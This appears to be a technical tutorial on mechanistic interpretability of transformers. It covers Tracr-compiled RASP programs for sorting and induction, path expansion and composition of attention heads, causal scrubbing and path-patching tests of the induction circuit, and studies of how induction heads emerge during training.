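The compiled model has more layers than the task requires. The dimension for the token "x" already holds a 1 wherever `is_x` does, so an OV matrix that maps that dimension to `frac_prevs` would give the same answers with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. Tracr computes `is_x` because the programmer included it in the program. A trained model that solved this task without an `is_x` variable would differ from this program, but not necessarily from every program a person might write.

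### Sorting with two attention layers

A second example, `sort_unique`, sorts a list of numbers with no repeats:

```
target_pos = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
sort       = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

It counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, which gives that token's place in the sorted list, and then moves every token to its place. (The listing in the paper has `<=` in place of `<`. That would count each token itself and put everything one place too far along, and the paper's text describes counting only smaller tokens.)

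| | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller tokens | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention layer 1 writes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Feed-forward layer 1 writes `target_pos` | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention layer 2 writes `sort` | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The first attention layer uses the counting method from section 2. Tracr raises the score of BOS from 1/2 to 1 for this step so that it equals the scores of the selected tokens. The feed-forward layer then uses buckets to convert each 1/(*w* + 1) back to the count *w*. These fractions get closer together as the count grows. Counts of 1 and 2 give 1/2 and 1/3, but the fractions for 99 and 100 differ by only 0.0001, so longer lists need much steeper bucket edges.

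In the second attention layer, each position attends to the token whose `target_pos` equals its own index. Position 0 attends to the 2, position 1 to the 3, and so on. Because every position attends to exactly one token, the head can copy one-hot values. The residual stream has 25 dimensions, six of them for `target_pos`. One of the six is never used, because the compiler allows for a count of 5, but at most four tokens in a list of five can be smaller than a given token.

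With repeated numbers, `sort_unique` would send two tokens to the same place. Weiss and colleagues' original sorting program breaks ties by position, using a selector that combines several conditions with "and" and "or". Tracr doesn't support such selectors, so Lindner and colleagues add a small multiple of the position to each number before sorting. Two 3s might become 3.0 and 3.2.

### Compiling the induction program

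The induction program in section 2 doesn't compile as written either, because it joins two selectors with `and`. RASP allows this, but Tracr accepts only selectors with one key variable and one query variable.

A real head could implement `and`. Adding the two QK matrices gives a score of 2 to pairs that meet both conditions and at most 1 to all others, so a BOS score of 1.5 separates them. The same sum fails for `or` because pairs that meet both conditions score 2 and pairs that meet only one score 1. Once the compiler has multiplied the scores by 100, softmax gives almost no weight to a pair that scored 1 if another scored 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that no QK matrix avoids this when the selectors' variables have separate dimensions, except for conditions of a very restricted form. A programmer can solve the problem by combining the two variables into one whose values are pairs, but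 the new variable needs a dimension for every pair, so two variables with 20 values each would need 400.

For induction there is a simpler fix. Tracr can compile a model with a causal mask, which makes the second condition unnecessary. Two lines are then enough:

```
prev = aggregate(select(indices, indices, key == query - 1), tokens)
out  = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, ==), tokens)
```

Following Tracr's rules by hand for the letters "a", "b" and "c" and a maximum length of four gives a 16-dimensional stream and two heads:

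| | Previous-token head | Induction head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention layer | 1 | 2 |
| QK matrix, apart from BOS | 100 from each position to the one before | 100 from each letter in `tokens` to the same letter in `prev` |
| OV matrix | Copies each letter from `tokens` to `prev` | Copies each letter from `tokens` to `out` |

K-composition is easy to see in this layout because the induction head reads its keys from the three `prev` dimensions, and only the previous-token head writes to them. On "a b c a", the attention score from the final "a" to "b" is 100 because `prev` holds "a" at the position of "b", and the head copies "b" into `out`.

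The compiled version is still a poor match for what a language model has to do, because ordinary text often repeats a token more than once. At the final "a" in "a b a b a c a", the head would have to average the three tokens that followed the earlier "a"s. Tracr doesn't support categorical averages, so this program is strictly limited to inputs where each token has at most one earlier match.

### Compressing a compiled model with gradient descent

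Tracr's layout is wasteful, and Lindner and colleagues tested what gradient descent would do if it could change only how the stream stores the variables. They took a compiled model with *D* dimensions and added a *D* by *d* matrix, W, with *d* smaller than *D*. W compresses each layer's output to *d* dimensions as the layer writes to the stream, and Wᵀ expands the stream's contents back to *D* when a layer reads them. All layers share W, and the compiled weights stay frozen.

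Training minimized the sum of two losses, averaged over inputs:

L_out = the error in the compressed model's final output

L_layer = Σ_i (h_i − ĥ_i)²

Here h_i and ĥ_i are the outputs of layer *i* in the compiled and compressed models. L_out is the cross-entropy for categorical outputs and the squared error for numerical ones. The layer term makes the compressed model less likely to compute the right answer in a different way. The two terms had equal weight, though other weightings gave similar results. Each run had 300,000 steps with batches of 256 inputs and took one to four hours on two processor cores.

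The `frac_prevs` model could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but it performed worse with fewer than 6. To see how the compression matrix W represented each variable, Lindner and colleagues took a version compressed to eight dimensions and computed the dot products between the directions W assigned to the original 14 dimensions.

| Original dimensions | In the eight-dimensional model |
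| --- | --- |
| Token "x", `is_x`, `frac_prevs` | Mostly separate dimensions, with some overlap between token "x" and `is_x` |
| Tokens "a", "b" and "c" | Dropped |
| Positions | Kept, in overlapping directions |

The program's output doesn't depend on whether a token is "a", "b" or "c", so dropping them does no harm. The positions are in superposition, which does little harm because each place in the sequence has only one position number. Token "x" and `is_x` also overlap, but because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most, did not make the same selection because it doesn't take into account which variables the program uses.

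The sorting model's layer outputs, by contrast, didn't match the compiled model's, even though its accuracy was nearly perfect. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, stayed at around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to `target_pos`. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model used only one dimension and seems to have stored the position as a number. They inferred this from the average output of each layer and didn't test it by changing the number and checking where the tokens went.

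Of the five senses in which two models can match, these models differ in their encoding and, as expected, their weights. The behaviour is almost unchanged. The division of work couldn't change, because every head and feed-forward layer kept its compiled weights. The algorithm, described in plain terms, is also the same, since the model still finds each token's place and then moves the token there.

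A stricter test of the algorithm could pass or fail depending on whether it looks for a position as a number or as a one-hot vector. A linear map can turn a one-hot position into a number by multiplying each coordinate by its position and summing. No linear map can do the reverse, because the numbers 0, 1 and 2 lie on a line and the three one-hot vectors don't. A researcher who used a linear map to look for a one-hot `target_pos` in the compressed model would therefore not find one, even though the model encodes the same information as a number.

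This result covers only one variable in one small program, but the setup strongly favoured the programmer's layout. Gradient descent could not change the heads or the feed-forward layers, and L_layer penalized this kind of departure from the compiled model. Neither restriction applies in ordinary training, so there is little reason to expect a trained model to use one-hot variables just because a programmer would. Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, since the compiler's labels no longer describe exactly what the model does. They also see it as a way to study which encodings networks tend to use.

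### What compiled models leave out

Some of Tracr's limits come from RASP. The language is for tasks with a definite output at each position, whereas a language model outputs probabilities, and its circuits often work by making some tokens more likely and others less likely. RASP's selectors also either select a position or don't, so a compiled head can't give one position twice the attention of another. Lindner and colleagues still compiled programs for every task in Weiss and colleagues' paper, after rewriting a few of the programs. *ALTA* describes a later compiler that adds loops.

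Tracr's compiled models are also inefficient. They reserve dimensions for variables that are no longer used, while trained models probably reuse dimensions. Better compression and a proper solver for assigning layers could improve efficiency.

Compiled models are also tidier than trained ones. Each variable is aligned with the coordinate axes of the residual stream, so someone can read the program directly from the activations. Rotating the residual stream would hide this alignment, but the variables would still be orthogonal and the layers would still be hand-constructed lookup tables.

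Lindner and colleagues think better compilers could fix most of these problems, but they don't expect compiled models ever to be as complicated as real ones, and they doubt that anyone will compile a full language model. This matters because Tracr's main purpose is to test interpretability tools on models whose workings are already known. A tool might succeed only because a compiled model's variables are so neatly separated, so they treat such tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also concede that a method relying on features found only in trained models could fail on a compiled model and still work on a real one.

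## The induction circuit as read from trained weights and tested by intervention

Trained models lack the labels that Tracr's compiled models have for every dimension, so Elhage and colleagues had to work out what the weights do by multiplying them together. To make this manageable, they trained Transformers with no feed-forward layers and at most two attention layers. They also ignored normalization, which left the softmax inside each head as the only nonlinear step.

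### Expanding a model into paths

Write *t* for the input as a matrix with one one-hot row per token, W_E for the embedding and W_U for the unembedding. A model with no attention layers computes

logits = t W_E W_U

The product W_E W_U is a table with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. Such a model sees only the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, the formula becomes

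logits = t W_E W_U + Σ_h A_h t W_E W_OV,h W_U

where A_h is the attention pattern of head *h*. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because multiplying out the layers turns the model into a sum with one term for each route from input to output.

Two tables describe each head. The OV table, W_E W_OV W_U, lists how attending to a given token changes the logit of every token in the vocabulary. The QK table, W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ, lists how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token, leaving aside the effect of position. Rotating the residual stream changes neither table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

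### One-layer models as lookup tables

Together, the two tables show that a head in a one-layer model works on triples: an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these skip-trigrams, since any amount of text can separate the earlier token from the other two. One of their examples is "Israel", then later "K", followed by "nes", as in Knesset, the name of Israel's parliament.

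A head can't adjust the probability of each triple independently. The QK table determines how much "in" attends to an earlier "keep", and the OV table determines what "keep" makes more likely, whichever token is attending to it. So if one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such mistakes, which would be hard to explain from the model's outputs alone.

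Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying. They attended to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and made those tokens more likely. Some heads came close to induction. For example, the tokenizer stores " Ralph" with a leading space as one token, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". A head at "R" can attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

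A one-layer model has little in it to compare with a program. Elhage and colleagues liken their understanding of such a model to knowing how to query a large database: the method is clear, but the contents are too extensive for anyone to hold in mind.

### How heads in different layers combine

Heads in a second layer read a residual stream that the first layer has changed. An earlier head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values. In the table, OV₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix, and QK₂ and OV₂ are the later head's QK and OV matrices.

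| Type | What the earlier head changes | Matrix product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-composition | What the later head looks for | OV₁ QK₂ |
| K-composition | What the later head finds at each position | QK₂ OV₁ᵀ |
| V-composition | What the later head copies | OV₁ OV₂ |

V-composition chains two movements of information. For example, two previous-token heads in a row can fetch the token two places back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has a combined attention pattern and OV matrix. Q- and K-composition change where a head attends, in ways that a single head in a one-layer model generally cannot reproduce.

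To find out which heads combine, they divided the size of each product by the sizes of its two factors. For K-composition, the score is

‖QK₂ OV₁ᵀ‖ / (‖QK₂‖ ‖OV₁‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if the later head's keys ignore every direction in which the earlier head writes. Its scale takes some getting used to. Two heads with 64 equally strong dimensions score only 1/8 when those dimensions line up perfectly, while randomly oriented heads in a 768-dimensional stream score about 0.04. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the score expected from random matrices.

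The published figure for the two-layer model showed strong K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, and almost no other composition. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, with some attention to the current token and the one two places back. Most of the other heads seemed to work independently, as a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

The figure contained an error. To save time, the software had reordered the matrices in the product, which preserves eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. The figure therefore measured only whether the later head builds its queries from the same kind of information that the earlier head supplies to its keys. Induction heads do this, so they stood out, while other kinds of composition did not show up. In the corrected figure, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads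 also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Elhage and colleagues checked V-composition separately, since many weak virtual heads could add up to a large effect. They ran the model once to save its attention patterns, then again with those patterns fixed and each head's output saved but not added to the residual stream. In the next run, each head contributed only its saved output, so no path could pass through more than one head. Repeating the procedure allowed paths through two heads. These extra paths reduced the loss only slightly, so virtual heads contributed little in this model. The test left Q- and K-composition intact because the attention patterns stayed fixed.

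### Induction in the trained weights

The circuit in the trained model follows the two-step RASP program in section 2. A previous-token head supplies the keys, and an induction head matches the current token against them and copies the token at the matching position.

The induction head's QK matrix and the previous-token head's OV matrix combine into a matching table, W_E QK₂ OV₁ᵀ W_Eᵀ. Its entry for tokens *u* and *v* gives the attention score between a current token *u* and a position preceded by *v*. In section 3's compiled induction model, this table has 100 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the head attends only to exact matches.

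A trained head can't produce that table for a real vocabulary. With 64 dimensions per head, the matching table has rank at most 64, whereas a perfect table for 50,000 tokens has rank 50,000. The head has to compress the tokens, so some will partly match others. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers*, a LessWrong post, argues that induction on arbitrary pairs of tokens would need surprisingly efficient compression. Its quick tests on a two-layer Transformer suggested that the ideal mechanism is incomplete, but its two more detailed explanations didn't fit the results well either.

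Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to check whether the tables, taken as a whole, match and copy. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue in the OV table means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, as copying should. Random matrices have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many that are complex numbers. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied. In the two-layer model, the induction heads stood out because the eigenvalues of both their OV tables and their matching tables were overwhelmingly positive.

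A high K-composition score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, so this test isn't circular, even though Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads by their scores. Reversing the sign of a head's W_Q leaves the score unchanged but flips the sign of every eigenvalue of the matching table. The reversal also leaves unchanged the measure that the software computed by mistake, so the bug doesn't undermine this result.

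Positive eigenvalues are weaker evidence of copying than they may seem, however. Consider an OV table for two tokens:

| Attended token | Effect on logit for "a" | Effect on logit for "b" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | −1 | 3 |
| b | −2 | 4 |

A head's matrix from attended tokens to output logits can have eigenvalues of 1 and 2, both positive, even though attending to "a" makes "a" less likely. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so they show whether a head copies on average, but not whether it copies every token. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this and treat positive eigenvalues as strong but inconclusive evidence of copying.

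Another test used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The model had never trained on text like this, and knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help predict it. The induction heads still attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. When a head finds no match in a text, it attends to the first token and does nothing, much as a Tracr head attends to BOS by default.

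Tests on random sequences show how a head behaves, but several mechanisms could produce that behaviour. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that researchers use "induction head" for both a mechanism found in toy models and a pattern of behaviour in models of any size. A head can meet the behavioural definition even if no previous-token head supplies its keys.

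### A different program with the same output

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a follow-up by researchers at Anthropic, reports signs of another mechanism in GPT-2. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so heads can copy positions as well as tokens. In this mechanism, an earlier head finds a previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there. The paper calls this pointer arithmetic, by analogy with programs that calculate with memory addresses.

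In RASP, with a comparison written in Tracr's style, the program is:

```
dup = aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <), indices)
out = aggregate(select(indices, dup, key == query + 1), tokens)
```

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two mechanisms side by side. On "a b c a", they work as follows:

| | With a previous-token head | With pointer arithmetic |
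| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the first head acts | At "b" | At the final "a" |
| What it fetches | The previous token, "a" | The position of the earlier "a", 0 |
| What the second head matches | The current token against stored previous tokens | Position 0 + 1 against every position |
| Type of composition | K-composition | Q-composition |

The QK matrix can add 1 to a position if positions have sinusoidal embeddings. Each pair of dimensions then represents position *p* as (cos *ωp*, sin *ωp*), and rotating the pair by the angle *ω* gives the vector for *p* + 1.

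Both programs use one head in each of two layers and give the same answer when there is one earlier match, but their intermediate variables differ. With several matches, their answers can differ too. In "a b a c a", the earlier "a"s are at positions 0 and 2. If `dup` is a number, the first head averages them to 1, and the second head wrongly attends to position 2, which holds "a". If each position has its own direction, the average still points partly to both 0 and 2, so the second head can attend to both "b" and "c". The previous-token version avoids this problem because it never averages positions.

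Elhage and colleagues' models could not have learned pointer arithmetic, one of the two programs, because they add position information only when a head computes its queries and keys, so it never enters the residual stream. This design choice has nothing to do with induction.

### Swapping inputs to test the circuit

Weight tables can show that a circuit exists without showing how much of a head's behavior it explains. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, introduced a way to measure this. The method starts from a hypothesis about what each part of a model computes and makes every swap of activations that the hypothesis allows.

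Suppose we hypothesize that one component checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Its activation on an input that starts with 5 should then be interchangeable with its activation on one that starts with 8. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its activation can come from any input. Replacing the activation this way removes its connection to the current input but still gives later layers the kind of values they normally receive, unlike setting it to zero. If the hypothesis is right, the model's average loss should stay the same with these replacements.

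Redwood ran its induction test on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. As in Elhage and colleagues' models, position information never entered the residual stream. The researchers used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They measured the loss on web text only after tokens for which induction generally helps more than knowing common word pairs. They chose these tokens from overall statistics and kept the cases in which induction gave the wrong answer.

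The model's loss on this text was 0.160. When the two induction heads received a random other text as input, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference, 0.053, is what an account of the heads has to explain:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss after the swaps) / 0.053

Redwood then tested the textbook account. Under this account, an induction head's values come directly from the token embeddings, its queries come directly from the current token's embedding, and its keys come only from the previous token through the previous-token head. In the test, everything else that reached the induction heads came from the other text.

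This recovered only 35% of the difference, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Redwood had asked some of the researchers behind the induction-heads work to guess the result beforehand, and their guesses were about right. They evidently hadn't expected the minimal circuit to be complete. Redwood then relaxed the account step by step:

| Account | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
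| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what all first-layer heads typically contribute | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use three consecutive tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads unaltered | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replaces that last step with a more specific claim | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first change reflects that many first-layer heads often attend to the current token. They add transformed copies of it to the stream, and the induction heads learned to read these copies as well as the original embedding. Because Redwood took the attention patterns from the other text, this account includes only what the first-layer heads do regardless of context. The account also lets other heads that sometimes attend to the previous token contribute to the keys.

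Allowing three consecutive tokens lets the induction heads look for longer matches. Including more than three tokens brought little further improvement.

The remaining gap came largely from first-layer heads whose attention varies with the text. Three of them often attend to earlier copies of the current token. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unaltered raised the total to 91%, but made the account vaguer because it no longer specified what those heads had to do.

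Redwood also made a more specific claim about the three heads that attend to copies. First-layer heads read only token embeddings, so attending to an earlier "a" gives the same output as attending to the current "a". Redwood therefore computed these three heads' contribution to the queries as if they always attended to the current token. With the keys and values handled as in the three-token account, this recovered 86%.

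Even the previous-token head did not always attend to the previous token. It often skipped back past a curly apostrophe, which the tokenizer had split into two tokens, and it behaved unusually after "a" and "an". Adding a rough rule for such cases raised the total from 86% to 89%.

The induction program is recognizable in all of this, and much of what the textbook account leaves out has little to do with the algorithm. Reading the current token in several transformed versions changes the encoding, and having several heads supply the previous token changes how the work is divided. Allowing for both raised the share recovered from 35% to 62%. Using longer matches requires a different program, such as the order-*k* constructions in section 2, because the two-line version in section 3 can't use them.

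### One head with two jobs

In a follow-up, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) applied a stricter measure to a model of the same design. They averaged the absolute change in loss over every token, so an improvement on one token couldn't offset a worse prediction on another. The textbook account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding the other first-layer heads at the relevant positions raised this to 48.6%, and a three-token window raised it to 55.2%.

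To see what was missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual predictions. The account did badly on names and other words that tend to recur, even where induction didn't apply. They concluded that one of the two induction heads also follows a simpler rule, which they call parroting. The head attends to tokens that are likely to appear again once they have appeared, regardless of what came before them, and copies them. Letting this head's keys also depend on the attended token raised the share explained to 73.5%.

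Parroting needs only one layer and closely resembles the copying in one-layer models. A programmer would probably give it a separate head, but in the trained model a single head adds the attention scores for parroting and induction before the softmax, and the same OV matrix copies whatever the head attends to. Removing this head damages induction, but it is only partly correct to call the head the induction step, because it also does parroting.

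### What the recovered percentage can show

A low percentage is good evidence against an account, because it means supposedly irrelevant inputs affect the model's loss. A high percentage is harder to interpret. The percentage can be negative, and it can exceed 100% if the swaps happen to improve the model, so it isn't a true fraction of anything. It also depends on the texts and the baseline, so Redwood's 35% and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 28.2% are not measurements of the same quantity.

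Averaging can hide errors. If the swaps raise the loss by 0.1 on half the texts and lower it by 0.1 on the other half, the average is unchanged and the account scores 100%. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, another Alignment Forum post, constructs false hypotheses that pass the test this way. This can happen with induction because copying sometimes gives the wrong prediction. One of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' texts mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". The full model predicts a second "Folk", so weakening its induction heads improves the prediction.

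Using absolute differences would prevent this cancellation, but Redwood had reason to prefer the average because some variation in a model's predictions is noise, and an account of why the model performs well shouldn't have to reproduce it. The better choice depends on whether the aim is to explain overall performance or each prediction.

The test also can't distinguish between two descriptions of a component that always give the same output. In an example from *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a component checks whether 1/*x* is less than 1/*y* for positive numbers, and the hypothesis is that it checks whether *x* is greater than *y*. The hypothesis passes perfectly, although the calculation is different. Breaking the hypothesis into smaller steps makes the test stricter. In the post's experiment with different orders for adding four digits, hypotheses with the wrong order did worse.

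This limitation matters for induction because Redwood's hypotheses specified only which inputs the heads used, not what the heads did with them. A head that attended wherever the current and stored tokens differed could have scored just as well. The evidence that the QK matrix matches equal tokens and the OV matrix copies them comes from the weights and the attention patterns, not from the 86% figure.

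A high score also doesn't mean that an account includes every component involved. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is the majority vote of identical components. Any majority of them predicts the output perfectly, so an account that includes only three of five gets a perfect score.

### The same circuit with the current token hidden

*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) combined weight analysis and ablation to study masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The textbook induction circuit can't work unchanged in these models because a hidden position has no current token to match. The model has to compare the hidden token's neighbours with those of candidate tokens elsewhere in the text.

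Small attention-only diffusion models and next-token models, trained with the same architecture and data, learned induction with two layers but not with one. In the diffusion models, first-layer heads recorded the previous and next tokens at each position. Second-layer heads used these records to find the matching place, earlier or later in the text, and copy the answer from it.

Catruna and Radoi split the attention scores of representative induction heads into terms, one for each pair of query source and key source. In the largest term, the same kind of first-layer head supplied both the query and the key. Q-composition and K-composition therefore worked together, as the hidden token requires. In the two-layer models, removing either the main previous-token head or the main next-token head lowered the induction score, originally 3.5 to 3.9, by about 2 nats of log-probability.

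The layout was similar in all six models analyzed, three with two layers and three with three. Each had one dominant previous-token head and one dominant next-token head, though their head numbers varied between models. Each also had four or five induction heads in the second layer, although a programmer could use just one for each direction.

These models also used longer matches. Weaker first-layer heads attended two positions to the left or right, and removing one of them worsened predictions by 0.4 to 0.7 nats. The induction score was 2.28 nats when one token matched on each side of the hidden position and 4.29 nats when two matched on each side. Longer matches added almost nothing. The extra matching tokens made the induction heads attend more sharply to the correct position, which an all-or-nothing RASP selector can't do.

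## How induction heads form during training

Gradient descent builds the two heads of the induction circuit gradually, whereas a compiler writes both at once. When induction improves predictions on the training data and the model has at least two layers, training repeatedly produces the same solution, a previous-token head followed by an induction head. Before reaching it, the model makes predictions using cruder solutions that no compiler passes through. On some data, the model memorizes instead of learning induction.

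### An abrupt change early in training

For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without feed-forward layers, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. At each saved snapshot, they scored every head for induction on repeated random tokens. They also measured in-context learning, which here means that a model predicts later tokens better because it has more preceding text, with no change to its weights. They measured this as the difference between the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th.

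Both measures jumped in the same window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. The gap rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, so the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (as a geometric average). The gap then stayed at that level for the rest of training and was about the same in a two-layer model as in the largest one. Large models predict better overall, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens.

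The change produced a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. Individual predictions also changed as induction would suggest. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

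Two things happening together don't show that one causes the other, and each model had only one training run, mostly on the same text in the same order. The learning rate is another possible confound for the small models. They changed earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and their learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion. So Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction easier. In the altered models, each head mixes the key at position *j* with the key before it:

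new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a trainable number and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The mixing serves the same function as the previous-token head, so a single layer can match on what came before each position. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Removing most of the other heads, one at a time, raised the in-context learning score, apparently because the damaged models left more tokens for in-context learning to predict. The paper reports no ablations of the large models, because a full set would have taken too much compute. It instead gives examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head that copies random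 sequences also attends to the right word when a text repeats in another language. Another, given made-up lines with category labels, puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category.

The paper rates each argument separately for two claims, that induction heads cause some in-context learning and that they cause most of it:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
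| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Both appear at the same time | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| 3. Ablating the heads removes in-context learning | Strong | Strong for some, medium for most | No data |
| 4. The same heads do more abstract tasks | Not rated | Not rated | Plausibility only |
| 5. The known mechanism should have this effect | Strong for some, weak for most | Strong for some | Medium for some |
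| 6. Large models resemble small ones | Not rated | Not rated | Analogy only |
| Overall | Strong | Strong for some, medium for most | Medium |

The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models therefore rests on correlation. The paper's main alternative explanation is that other combinations of heads form at the same time and account for more of the improvement. The large-model results also don't show which of the two mechanisms in section 4 the models use, because tests on random text can't distinguish between them.

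### Three parts that have to learn together

Gradient descent makes small adjustments, so a sudden improvement needs explaining. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, reproduced the jump on a small task. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and the model had to predict its label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence. A two-layer attention-only model first learned to split its prediction between the two labels it had just read, which is right half the time. Its accuracy stayed at that level for a while, then jumped to 99.99%.

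A product of three numbers behaves in much the same way. Suppose that training has to make *abc* equal to 1 and that the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². Gradient descent then pushes *a* upwards at the rate

(1 − *abc*) *bc*

If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are already 1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as fast. When all three are small, changing any one of them has little effect on the loss, so they barely move for a long time and then rise together.

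Singh and colleagues looked for such factors in the induction circuit with a method they call clamping. They fixed part of the computation at its correct values from the first step of training and let the model learn the rest. If a plateau and a drop remained, the unfixed part still contained pieces that depended on each other.

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Loss during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
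| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Where a previous-token head attends | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's work | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
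| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

They concluded that three parts interact: the first layer's record of the previous token, the QK match and the OV copy. Copying could delay the whole circuit, although earlier work had mostly treated it as easy. More characters slowed the match and more labels slowed the copy, and either change delayed the jump. In Tracr these parts are separate matrices, and the compiler can fill in each one regardless of its progress on the others.

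The finished model was also far more redundant than the compiled one in section 3, which has one head per layer. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. The strongest head scored about 98% with the other seven switched off, and those seven scored about the same without it. Ablating any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, so testing heads one at a time would wrongly suggest that seven of the eight contributed nothing. Three previous-token heads fed the eight induction heads, with no one-to-one pairing.

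The model doesn't need the duplicate heads to solve the task. When Singh and colleagues allowed only one second-layer head throughout training, the model still solved it, whichever head they chose, but took longer. The extra heads seem to speed up learning. A compiler sets weights without training, so it wouldn't benefit from them in this way.

### Counting tokens before counting pairs

Partly formed circuits are easier to recognize when the simpler strategies that precede them have exact formulas. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained models on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a new chain with a vocabulary of two or three tokens, so a model had to estimate the chain's probabilities from the sequence itself.

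If the current token *i* has had *N_i* successors so far, *c_ij* of them were *j*, and there are *k* possible tokens, the best estimate of the probability that *j* comes next is (for chains drawn uniformly at random)

(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

Edelman and colleagues' two-layer attention-only models came close to this optimum, but only after two earlier stages. For the sequence "a b a b a c a", the predictions would be roughly:

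| Stage | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform guess | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Counts of single tokens | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Counts of pairs | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the middle stage the model favours "a", which has never followed "a" in this sequence. The loss hardly improved for a long time, then dropped as the model switched to counting pairs. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. Apart from the small corrections in the formula, it is the RASP program from section 2, which averages over all the matches. Tracr can't compile that program for repeated tokens, so here training came closer than the compiler could to implementing the program as written.

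Learning to count single tokens seems to delay learning to count pairs. Edelman and colleagues also trained models on chains in which every token is equally common in the long run, so that counting single tokens is useless. These models learned much faster, even when tested on the original chains. Mixing in sequences for which single-token counts gave the right answer slowed learning. One-layer models never got past counting single tokens, even with ten times the training. When the next token depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through four stages: uniform guesses, single tokens, pairs and finally triples.

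Training also left patterns in the weights that had no purpose in the final program. Shortly before the drop, the first layer favoured tokens any odd number of places back, though only the token one place back was useful. Edelman and colleagues connect this to the statistics of the chains. In a sequence that mostly alternates between two tokens, for example, the token three places back is usually the same as the token one place back.

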